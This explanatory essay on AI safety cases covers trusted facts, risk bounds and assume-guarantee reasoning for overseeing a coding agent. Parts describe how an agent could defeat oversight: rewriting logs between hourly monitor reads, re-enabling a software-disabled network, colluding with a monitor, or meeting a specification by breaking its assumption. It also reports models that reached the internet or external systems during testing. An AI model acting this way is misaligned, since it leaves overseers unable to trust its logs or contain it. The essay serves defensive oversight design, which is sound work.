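# Using trusted knowledge to narrow the scenarios an AI overseer must check

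## What an overseer must check and how a trusted fact shortens the list

Overseeing an AI system means checking whether it behaves safely, both before release and while people use it. The overseer may be a team of engineers, a software tool, another AI model, or some mixture of these. There are more possible situations than any overseer could examine. For example, a coding agent, which is an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, might work with or without internet access, access to passwords, or a reviewer watching. Each combination of these conditions could lead to a different outcome.

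Overseers can check fewer scenarios by taking some facts as known. If the machine has no network connection, they don't have to work out what the agent would do with one. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants and logicians who prove programs correct have reasoned this way for decades, and AI developers have recently adopted the method. It can cut the work by a large factor, but if an overseer believes something false about the machine, they may have no evidence about the situation the machine is really in.

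### Scenarios and safety cases

Here, a scenario is one complete combination of circumstances and system behaviour that could end safely or in failure. Risk analysts have long used the word. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the result would be. The answer is a list of triplets (s_i, p_i, x_i), each holding a scenario, its probability and its damage. Critics of an American study of reactor safety had objected that any such list is finite, though the possible scenarios are infinite, so it could omit an important one. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added an "other" category, with its own probability, for everything the analysts had not thought of.

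A different kind of gap arises when an analyst thinks of a scenario but deliberately skips it because a trusted fact rules it out. A trusted fact is a statement about the environment or the model that the analyst takes as known. Leaving a set of scenarios unchecked because of a trusted fact is called an exclusion.

Trusted facts usually appear in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. The standard definition covers safety only "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes the environment a separate step in its six-step framework for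 AI. Before arguing about what the AI itself might do, the developer must justify claims about its environment, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.

Identifying the right assumptions about the environment is hard. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same stage in conventional engineering and calls it "often the most difficult and fault-prone" part of building a system.

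### The set form

Write S for the set of all scenarios and K for a trusted fact. The scenarios in which K is true form a smaller set,

S_K = { s in S : K is true in s },

and the overseer checks only those. If every scenario in S_K turns out safe, the overseer has established a conditional: if K, then the system is safe. Engineers call K the assumption, and the safety that follows from it the guarantee. To conclude that the real system is safe, somebody must also show separately that K is true of it, a step known as discharging the assumption. (Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, has rules for combining such conditionals part by part.)

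Software engineers use a similar scheme. In their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated what a program must do from what its designers know about the world. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives their formula as K, S ⊢ R, which means that R follows from K and S. K stands for the assumptions about the world, R for the requirement, and S, in this formula only, for the specification of the program. A stock example is a train whose doors must stay closed while it moves. The program can't detect the motion directly and relies on a speed sensor, so if the sensor is broken, even a flawless program can open the doors while the train is moving. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) explains that the doors stay closed only if the software does its part and the assumptions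 about the sensor and the door mechanism also hold.

*Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) gives an example of an exclusion that works. Copper canisters hold nuclear waste deep underground, and pressure on a canister can eat into the copper. An analyst has six possible loads to consider, from 5 to 60 megapascals, and each may need a computationally demanding simulation. The analyst starts at 60 and works down to 40, where some copper survives, which in this example is enough to keep any release of radioactive material within the legal limit. A lighter load never does more damage than a heavier one, so the loads of 5, 20 and 30 must also be safe. The analyst can skip those three simulations and still reach the same verdict. Tosoni and colleagues caution that a full-scale model of a repository might not have such a consistent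 relation between load and damage, which this shortcut requires.

### A coding agent with eight features

Suppose eight yes/no questions describe the coding agent's situation. Can it reach a network? Can it reach other AI agents? Can it alter the logs of its own activity? Can it reason at length without leaving readable text? Are there passwords or other credentials on the machine? Is the human reviewer absent? Can the agent tell a test from real use? Does it have a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers? The answers can combine in 2^8 = 256 ways, and each combination is one scenario.

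The overseer now trusts three facts. "No network" removes half the list and leaves 128 scenarios. "No contact with other agents" leaves 64, and "the logs cannot be altered" leaves 32. The overseer examines those 32 and finds them all safe. It does not examine the other 224, seven-eighths of the list, which can be grouped by how many of the three facts are false in them.

| Trusted facts that are false | Scenarios | Examined? |
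|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | Yes |
| Exactly one | 96 (32 for each fact) | No |
| Exactly two | 96 (32 for each pair) | No |
| All three | 32 | No |

If the machine does have a network connection and the other two facts are true, the real situation is one of 32 scenarios that nobody examined. Some of them may be harmless, for instance because the agent has no dangerous skill, but the overseer has no evidence either way. The risk may also be greater than the count suggests, because overseers like to rely on facts such as "no network" that make harm difficult. The excluded scenarios therefore tend to be the ones in which an agent could do the most damage. Eight of these 32 combine a live network with credentials on the machine and an absent reviewer.

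The arithmetic also overstates what the overseer knows, because it treats the features as independent. If the agent could only ever meet other agents over the network, "no contact" simply followed from the network being off. If the network is actually live, the agent may also have contact with other agents, and the real situation is then one of 64 scenarios the overseer never examined. The list also includes only the features somebody thought to write down. A ninth feature would double it to 512 scenarios, and Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category was meant to account for such omissions.

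Written safety cases draw the same line. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. Their boundary includes the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, its permissions and the controls that monitor it. It excludes the base model as supplied, the internet and RobotCorp's corporate functions, which the argument depends on but offers no assurance of. Deliberate misuse by people belongs to a separate safety case. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether a case is coherent only because someone narrowed its boundary. The 256 scenarios show why someone might be tempted to do this, since each further trusted fact of this sort halves the list and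 simplifies the argument, whether or not the fact is true.

### What a trusted fact rests on

Four overseers could all write "no network" in a safety case and mean different things by it. The first has physical or structural support, having looked inside the machine and found no networking hardware. The second has a mathematical proof that the firewall program blocks every outgoing message. The third has a measurement, having run a script that tried to connect a thousand times and failed each time. The fourth has an emailed promise from the contractor who runs the machine.

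Physical and structural facts are the most reliable because they hold whatever the system does. Requirements engineers call such a fact a domain property and distinguish it from assumptions about components. For example, a train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero, which is a domain property. The claim that the train's speed sensor works is an assumption, because sensors break. Some facts about an AI model's architecture may be equally reliable, such as a limit on how much computation the model can do before it has to write something down.

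Proof can cover every case at once, which no amount of testing does, but only within a given context. Bloomfield and Rushby describe verification as showing that an implementation is correct with respect to its specifications, subject to assumptions about the environment. The firewall proof, for example, doesn't cover traffic that bypasses the firewall through a second cable.

Testing alone can support only limited claims about reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about even. Aviation requires a failure rate of around one in a billion per hour for catastrophic faults, which would take roughly 115,000 years to support by testing alone. AI developers mostly need far weaker claims, but much of what they take as known about a model comes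 from capability tests. A failed attempt on such a test shows inability only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

A promise can be reliable, and it may be the only assurance available. Clymer and colleagues' example, that companies will follow the terms of service, is a promise about other people's future conduct. RobotCorp is in a similar position with its supplier. Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer could build on a safety case for the base model if the developer provided one, but that developers do not currently make these available.

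Someone must list the facts before anyone can sort them by how well they are supported. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, criticizes one policy for acknowledging that safety cases need many assumptions but not stating them. For automated monitoring, it suggests assumptions such as that the model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning and that the monitor and the model do not collude. Either assumption would rule out many scenarios.

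### How a trusted fact fails

Sometimes the trusted fact was never true. In 2026, a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave Claude models internet access during security tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The belief that the models had no internet access was wrong from the start, and more checking of scenarios without a network would not have exposed the error.

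Other facts hold only for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues tie every safety claim to a deployment window, a stated period after which the developer must make the case again, because users find new ways to get around a model's restrictions and the model may keep learning. RobotCorp's window is three months. If RobotCorp moved from Gemini 2.5 to a successor within that window, the agent would lose permission to add code to the product until someone revalidated the case. A fixed end date works for facts that go out of date slowly, but it misses a fact that becomes false in the second week.

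A trusted fact can also be true of a different system from the one the overseer must check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, or covertly working against its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. Tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capability for stealth that the tested model lacked. Barrett and colleagues list this among the open defeaters, which are specific doubts that could undermine a step in the argument. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to DeepMind's own staff or to the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees.

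The remaining possibility is that the overseen system makes the fact false. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), a paper on generating controllers automatically from specifications, gives a simple example. A controller must keep a signal called "out" on until its environment sends a signal called "in". The environment might never send "in", so no controller can guarantee success without some assumption. If a designer assumes that "out" eventually goes off, the specification requires the controller to succeed only when that assumption is true. A worthless controller can then satisfy the specification by leaving "out" on forever, which makes the assumption false, even if "in" never arrives.

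An agent could do the same to "no network" if only a software setting keeps the connection off. OpenAI tightened its isolation in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The coding agent's overseer must therefore also check that none of the 32 remaining scenarios gives the agent a way to open the network, contact other agents or rewrite the logs. Sixteen of them have credentials on the machine, and the overseer should check those first.

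## How doubt about a trusted fact limits the safety claim

When an overseer checks only the scenarios in which a trusted fact K is true, it can show only that the system is safe if K is true. The real system's safety depends on how likely K is to be false, and on how likely failure is when K is true and when it is false. Even if the overseer is 99% sure of K, the remaining 1% of doubt often matters far more than anything the overseer found while checking.

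### Splitting the risk in two

A failure happens either with K true or with K false, and never both. The probability of failure is therefore the sum of two terms,

P(failure) = P(failure | K) P(K) + P(failure | not K) P(not K),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Checking the scenarios in which K is true gives the overseer evidence about P(failure | K) and about nothing else in the formula.

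*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to scientific reports about catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even if the report concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, only the first term would fall to zero, and the one-in-a-million chance from the second term would remain.

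The condition in their version is broader than a single trusted fact because it covers the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. An overseer can likewise misjudge a scenario even when K is true, so P(failure | K) has to include that risk.

When a reported risk is extremely low, extra uncertainty tends to raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point, while accepting that for risks in general, uncertainty could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. As an extreme example, the 2017 legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the total risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument is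 wrong and the risk if it is.

### The conservative bound

Write p for the risk if K holds, x for the doubt about K, and q for the risk if K is false. The total is then p(1 − x) + qx. Overseers often have no good estimate of q, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives an upper limit that needs no knowledge of the excluded scenarios:

P(failure) ≤ p(1 − x) + x = p + x − px.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives the same expression for safety software. An expert is confident, with probability 1 − x, that the software fails on no more than a fraction p of the occasions when it has to act, and x is the remaining doubt. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the software fails at exactly that rate with probability 1 − x and fails every time with probability x. Averaging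 over these two possibilities gives a probability of failure on any given occasion of p + x − px.

One motivating case was Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in one in 10,000 made it safe to treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. Under the bound, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the one in 10,000 figure, which is much more than reasonable confidence.

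Suppose that for the coding agent, p is one in a million per deployment and the doubt about "no network" is 1%. The bound is then 0.01000099, or about 1%. If the overseer works through the 32 remaining scenarios again and reduces p to one in a billion, the bound is still about 1%. Halving the doubt would cut the bound by about half. As Bishop and colleagues note, the two numbers are interchangeable in the formula, so the larger one mostly determines the bound, and in realistic cases that is usually the doubt.

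### How likely failure is when the fact is false

The bound may be too pessimistic, since a live network doesn't make disaster certain. Suppose all 32 scenarios in which only "no network" is false are equally likely, and only the eight with both credentials and an absent reviewer are harmful. Then q is 0.25. The table shows how much q matters when the doubt about K is 1%.

| Risk if K is false (q) | Failures per million deployments, p = one in a million | Failures per million deployments, p = one in a billion |
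|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1 |

With q at 0.1, the doubt contributes 0.1% instead of 1%, so accounting for the objection can reduce that contribution by a factor of ten or more. But better checking makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where failure is very unlikely even if the trusted fact is false.

Bishop and colleagues agree that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. It improves soon after the system is seen to work, because a single success rules out the possibility that the system always fails. In their example, an expert is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the expert can safely assume only a rate of 0.0105. This falls to 0.0030 after one success, 0.00085 after ten, and 0.00057 after fifty. These figures hold only if the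 tests represent real use and the testers notice every failure. A trusted fact about the environment makes the first condition hard to meet. If the test machine has no network and the real one does, fifty successes give no information about q.

There is also a case for leaving q high. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that the LHC would be acceptable if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, qx would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if x, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument, were only one in 10,000, q would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume so low a value "without some substantive argument". The coding agent's overseer faces much the same problem, because a low q is a claim about scenarios that nobody examined, and overseers tend to exclude the dangerous ones. It seems reasonable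 to start from q = 1 and lower it only for a stated reason.

### Several trusted facts at once

A safety case usually relies on many facts. Suppose it relies on twenty, each 99% certain. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their individual 1% chances of being false, or 20%, so the probability that all twenty are true is at least 80%. This is the union bound, and it requires no assumption about how the facts are related. If the facts are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

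Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this arithmetic for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on seven components, so to be 95% confident in it, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each, whether one adds the doubts or multiplies the probabilities. Confidence that high is rare in this field. Barrett and colleagues also had a panel of language models estimate how likely each of eight known doubts about the full case was to be valid. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, though the developer could presumably reduce many of those doubts with more work.

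Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that both methods make a more thorough safety case look weaker, because every added claim lowers the total. But leaving an assumption unwritten doesn't remove the doubt about it. A safety paper for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used an argument of about 30 steps to put one catastrophic risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculated that an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did contain a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw did no harm in this case.

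The facts in a safety case are seldom independent. The seven-day claim relies on monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the model down, and all three may share a budget and a team. For the coding agent, a single wrong configuration file might falsify "no network", "no contact with other agents" and "the logs cannot be altered" at once. If each of these facts is 99% certain and they are independent, the chance that all three are false is one in a million. If only the file can falsify them, that chance is 1%, or 10,000 times higher. The chance that all three are true also rises, from about 97% to 99%. A shared cause makes it less likely that any of the facts is false, but if one is, they all are, and the agent has a network, other agents to contact and logs it can rewrite.

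This matters most where one safeguard is meant to back up another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with two steps, each of which an agent passes with probability r. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task in two attempts with probability r^2. If one hidden factor decides both, the probability is r. When r is 1%, the shared factor raises the probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a method that combines doubts differently depending on how independent and diverse the claims are.

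### What a trusted fact saves in testing

Exclusions are usually meant to save work, and for testing the saving is easy to estimate. If a system fails in a fraction r of trials, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At 99% confidence, the same claim takes about 4,600 trials.

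If the overseer wants that 95% bound separately for each of the coding agent's scenarios, testing all 256 would take 768,000 trials, while testing the 32 left by the three trusted facts would take 96,000. The saving shrinks or disappears if the overseer needs only an overall failure rate and can draw trials at random from real use, because 3,000 trials are then enough for any number of scenarios and none need to be excluded. But Bloomfield and Rushby, in their report on assuring AI systems, call this kind of sampling very demanding because the test set-up must reproduce the actual environment and the testers must know how often each situation arises.

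The 3/n rule covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. Three thousand trials on a machine with no network put no limit on what happens with one. Thirty successful trials with the network on, by contrast, would support a 95% upper bound of about 10% on q, which would cut the contribution of a 1% doubt from 1% to 0.1%. (A later section deals with auditing excluded scenarios.)

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If they may be correlated, a cautious assessor can even lose confidence as successes accumulate, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A very long run of successes may indicate that the trials are too similar, so that a thousand of them carry little more information than a few.

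Knowledge of how a system was designed and built can also reduce the testing it needs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure normally give even odds of another n. If engineers have examined the system and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours support an expectation of about 10n more. An operator who needs 100,000 hours without a failure could then test for 10,000. This reduction depends on the 95% figure, which is a judgement that somebody has to justify.

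How far a test result goes can depend on a single trusted fact. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues re-examined a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each tried a four-step task. The testers started the model at the beginning of each step, ran it ten times there, and saw it fail every time. In real use an agent might make many attempts, and what matters is whether a failure sends it back to the start. If each step succeeds with a small probability s, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bs^4 when every failure wipes out all progress, and (Bs)^4/24 when the agent keeps what it has achieved. The second grows much faster with B. For a completion risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, the same forty failures cover 169 attempts in the first case and only 10 in the second. An overseer who allows 169 attempts is trusting that failures erase progress. Both figures further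 assume that success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in deployment, which the test doesn't check. (Evidence that a model lacks an ability has a section of its own.)

### When to exclude and when to work on the fact

The decomposition lets the overseer compare qx, the risk from doubt about the fact, with p and with the total acceptable risk. If qx is well below both, excluding scenarios based on the fact adds little risk, and further checking of the remaining scenarios is still useful. If qx is larger than p, even perfect checking of those scenarios can remove only p, so effort is better directed at reducing doubt about the fact.

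Suppose the acceptable risk for the coding agent is 0.1% per deployment. With x at 1% and q at 0.25, the doubt about "no network" alone contributes 0.25%, so the safety claim fails however carefully the overseer checked. Two changes can repair the claim while keeping the exclusion. Taking the networking hardware out of the machine might reduce the doubt to 0.1%, and its contribution to 0.025%. Removing the credentials would lower q, because the agent could then do less damage if the network turned out to be live.

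A second, independent reason to believe the fact also reduces the doubt about it. Ord and colleagues praise an LHC safety analysis for arguing in layers. Black holes should decay at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and if they lost it, the damage would have been visible in stars long ago. If an inspection and a connection test would each miss a live network 1% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both would miss it only once in 10,000 times. But if the same technician did both on the wrong machine, the second check would add almost nothing.

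With several facts, the overseer has to divide the acceptable risk among them. If twenty facts share a 0.1% risk equally and q is set to 1, each must be 99.995% certain, which is a good reason to rely on fewer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how likely each is to be correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much effort it would take to resolve. Doubt about "no network" would rank high for the coding agent, since that assumption is dangerous if false and easy to check. An emailed promise from a contractor whose machines nobody may inspect is harder to verify. If the overseer also can't limit the damage from a false promise, it is safer to stop excluding the 32 scenarios with a live network and check them too.

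## Assume-guarantee reasoning: checking one part by assuming facts about the rest

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits a system into parts and checks each part separately, using assumptions about the other parts. It has formal rules for combining a safety claim that depends on an assumption with a separate proof that the assumption is true. Computer scientists developed the method to prove ordinary programs correct, and several research groups applied it to AI agents in 2026.

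### The triple and the basic rule

Programs that run at the same time can interfere with each other by changing shared data. Early methods for proving such programs correct started from finished code. Researchers proved each program correct in isolation, then proved that the proofs did not interfere. A failure in that last step could expose a false assumption that people had already built on. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) proposed writing the assumptions into the specification from the start. A rely-condition states what programmers may assume about interference from outside, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference their own program may cause. If each program's guarantee-condition satisfies the other programs' rely-conditions, each team can work from its own specification without a final interference check.

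Pnueli (1985), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, brought the idea into temporal logic, which describes how systems behave over time. The basic statement is a triple (A, M, P), where M is a part of a system, A is an assumption and P is the property that matters. The triple is true if, whenever M runs inside a system that satisfies A, that system also satisfies P. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write this as

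for every M′: if M || M′ ⊨ A, then M || M′ ⊨ P,

where || means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". The rest of the system, M′, can be anything at all. It may contain bugs or even work against M, as long as A remains true.

The simplest rule combines two triples:

1. (A, M1, P)
2. (true, M2, A)
3. Therefore (true, M1 || M2, P)

Here "true" is a condition that always holds, so the second line means that M2 ensures A whatever it runs with. Proving that line discharges the assumption. The rule can be justified in two steps. M2 is part of the combined system, so the combined system satisfies A. M1 is then part of a system that satisfies A, so the combined system satisfies P.

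The rule is useful because combined systems are so large. Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), describe the state explosion problem, in which the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten parts with five states each can have up to 5^10, or nearly ten million, combined states. Checking M1 against A instead of M2 avoids most of that work if A is much simpler than M2, but saves nothing if A has to describe M2 in full detail.

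### A worked example

A lecture by Păsăreanu, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, uses two small programs, Input and Output, that pass items along. Input reads an item ("in"), hands it over ("send"), waits for an acknowledgement ("ack") and starts again. Output takes the item ("send"), prints it ("out") and acknowledges it ("ack"). The required property, Order, is that "in" and "out" alternate, starting with "in".

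Input can't ensure Order by itself because it has no control over "out". Let A be the assumption that exactly one "out" happens between each "send" and the next "ack", and none at any other time. Under A, the only possible sequence is in, send, out, ack, repeated, so (A, Input, Order) is true. Output always does send, out, ack, so (true, Output, A) is also true. The rule then gives Order for the two programs together, without anyone having to examine their combined states.

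Now suppose a programmer speeds up Output by making it acknowledge each item before printing it. Input may then read a second item too early, and the sequence in, send, ack, in, out violates Order. Input hasn't changed, and (A, Input, Order) is still true. A team that had checked only Input would have a valid proof and a faulty system, because all it ever proved was "if A, then Order". (A later section covers proved software that failed for this reason.)

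### Replacing a part

Engineers can replace one component with another without rechecking the whole system if the new component assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. A component's contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption and G is a guarantee. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a component implements the contract if each of its possible behaviours either satisfies G or falls outside A.

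Suppose the new component's contract is (A′, G′), where A implies A′ and G′ implies G. The rest of the system already ensures A, regardless of which component it runs with, so A′ is true. The new component therefore guarantees G′, which implies G.

A monitor for the coding agent might raise an alarm within 60 seconds, assuming that log entries arrive in order. A replacement that needs only 10 seconds and accepts entries in any order is safe to install. Another replacement raises the alarm within one second, but only if the clocks on two machines agree. It guarantees more but assumes more, so the overseer must show that the clocks agree before installing it.

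Grumberg and Long prove a related result. If a new component can do only things the old one could do, any property in their logic that held with the old component still holds with the new one. Their logic can express claims about all possible runs, such as "no unapproved command ever executes", but not claims that something remains possible. For example, a replacement monitor might still block every bad command but be unable to resume a paused agent, leaving operators no way to restart the work.

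Replacement also eases a practical difficulty that Rushby describes in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011). Teams who design two components without knowledge of each other's work would need luck or unusual foresight for the assumptions and guarantees to fit. Rushby recommends Natarajan Shankar's approach, which treats the assumption as an idealized component. Designers prove that M1 works with this idealized component and later show that the real one does nothing the idealized one could not.

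### When each part relies on the other

The basic rule works in one direction, from M2 to M1. In many systems each part depends on the other, which suggests a second rule: if M1 guarantees G1 assuming G2, and M2 guarantees G2 assuming G1, then together they guarantee both. This reasoning is circular and sometimes proves false statements.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two processes. One repeatedly copies the value of d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both values start at 0. The first claim to check is that both values are always 0. The first process keeps c at 0 if d is always 0, and the second keeps d at 0 if c is always 0. The circular rule concludes that both stay at 0, which is correct. The second claim is that both values eventually become 1. If d eventually becomes 1, the first process will copy it into c, and if c eventually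 becomes 1, the second will copy it into d. Both conditionals are true again, but the rule's conclusion is false because the values stay at 0 forever.

Abadi and Lamport also point out that unrestricted circular reasoning could prove anything about any system. One could assume about each part exactly what one wants to prove about it.

The two claims can fail in different ways. "Always 0" can fail only if one process is the first to change its value. Until then the other value has always been 0, so the process that changed would be breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held, which the conditional rules out. "Eventually 1" fails only if the change to 1 never happens, so there is no moment at which either process breaks it.

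The repair is to require each guarantee to last one step longer than its assumption. If the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. Induction then removes the circularity:

- Before the run begins, nothing has broken either assumption, so both guarantees hold in the first state.
- If both guarantees hold for the first n states, so do both assumptions, because each is the other part's guarantee. Both guarantees therefore hold for the first n + 1 states.

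Both guarantees hold forever. The argument works only for assumptions that, if they fail, fail at a definite moment. Logicians call these safety properties, and the term covers any claim that something never happens, whether or not that thing would be dangerous.

An overseer can easily use the faulty kind of circular reasoning. Suppose a monitor reads the coding agent's log to catch attempts at tampering, and everyone trusts the log because the monitor would catch tampering. If the monitor examines each command before it runs, the induction works because an accurate log lets the monitor judge the next command correctly, which keeps the log accurate. If the monitor reads the log only once an hour, the agent could alter it between readings, and the monitor would find a clean record. The induction then fails because the monitor's guarantee no longer extends one step beyond its assumption that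 the log is accurate.

The trusted fact "no network" needs the same induction if only software keeps the connection off. The network must be off at the start, and nothing the agent can do while it is off may turn it on. The overseer checks the second condition by searching the 32 remaining scenarios for a way to turn the network on.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the circular form to groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent has a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions from its options. Each shield enforces one local obligation and assumes that the other agents all meet theirs. The contract certifies the group only if the obligations together imply the shared safety goal. Every obligation must also be a safety property in the formal logical sense.

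### Satisfying the formula by breaking the assumption

A statement of the form "if A, then P" is true whenever A is false. For someone checking a finished system, this only limits what the proof establishes. It becomes dangerous when a designer or an automatic tool builds a system to make the statement true, because the system can then satisfy it by making A false.

Abadi and Lamport considered a milder version of this worry. Under plain implication, a system can break its guarantee first and still meet its specification, provided its environment breaks the assumption later. They argued that no system could exploit this, because a system doesn't control its environment and so can't predict its behavior. An AI agent with administrator access partly controls its environment, so an overseer can't rely on this argument.

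*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) examines the problem for tools that generate controllers from specifications. The paper compares it to that of a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Their formal example is a system that must answer each request with a grant at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, then after the first request users must either ask again, which breaks the second assumption, or stop asking forever, which breaks the first. Either way an assumption fails, so the formula is true even though the system has done nothing useful. The controller in the first section that left a signal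 on forever met its specification through the same loophole.

Bloem and colleagues compare several ways of scoring the four possible outcomes. The numbers matter only for their order within each column.

| Outcome | Plain "if A, then P" | Extra credit for P | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, P true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A false, P true | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A true, P false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A false, P false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

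Plain implication treats three of the four outcomes as equally good. Giving extra credit for P encourages a system to deliver P even after A has failed, but a system that can't deliver P still scores higher by breaking A than by leaving it alone. Only the cooperative scoring ranks the failure of both A and P last. That order suits an overseer best, because a false assumption also invalidates the evidence from every check that relied on it.

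One repair, used in some synthesis tools, is to require a system to keep its own safety properties at least as long as its environment does. This rules out the system that never grants anything, because it misses a grant at a definite step, before any assumption has failed. But if the specification only requires a grant eventually, there is no such step, and the system is allowed again. The same distinction between requirements that fail at a definite step and those that don't also limits circular reasoning.

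Another repair is for designers to allow an assumption A only if the environment can keep it true whatever the system does. A tool can test this by swapping the roles and checking whether the environment has a strategy that satisfies A against every possible system. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) builds this requirement into its definition of an assumption, on the grounds that an agent that makes its assumption false loses its model of the world and may still not reach its goal.

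Bloem and colleagues consider the requirement rather strong, and it would exclude many convenient assumptions, but it seems well suited to trusted facts. For example, "the firewall setting stays off" does not meet the requirement if the agent can find credentials for changing it, while "the machine has no networking hardware" does if the agent can act only through software on that machine.

### Limiting the damage when an assumption fails

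A can fail even if the system never interferes with it. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When one plane too many arrives, the formula is already satisfied, so the system may stop serving planes altogether. A better system would respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away.

This property is often called graceful degradation, and robust synthesis tries to make it precise: a small violation of A should cause only a small violation of P. For safety properties, a natural measure is the number of time steps at which each one fails. A designer can then look for a system in which

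steps at which P fails ≤ k × (steps at which A fails),

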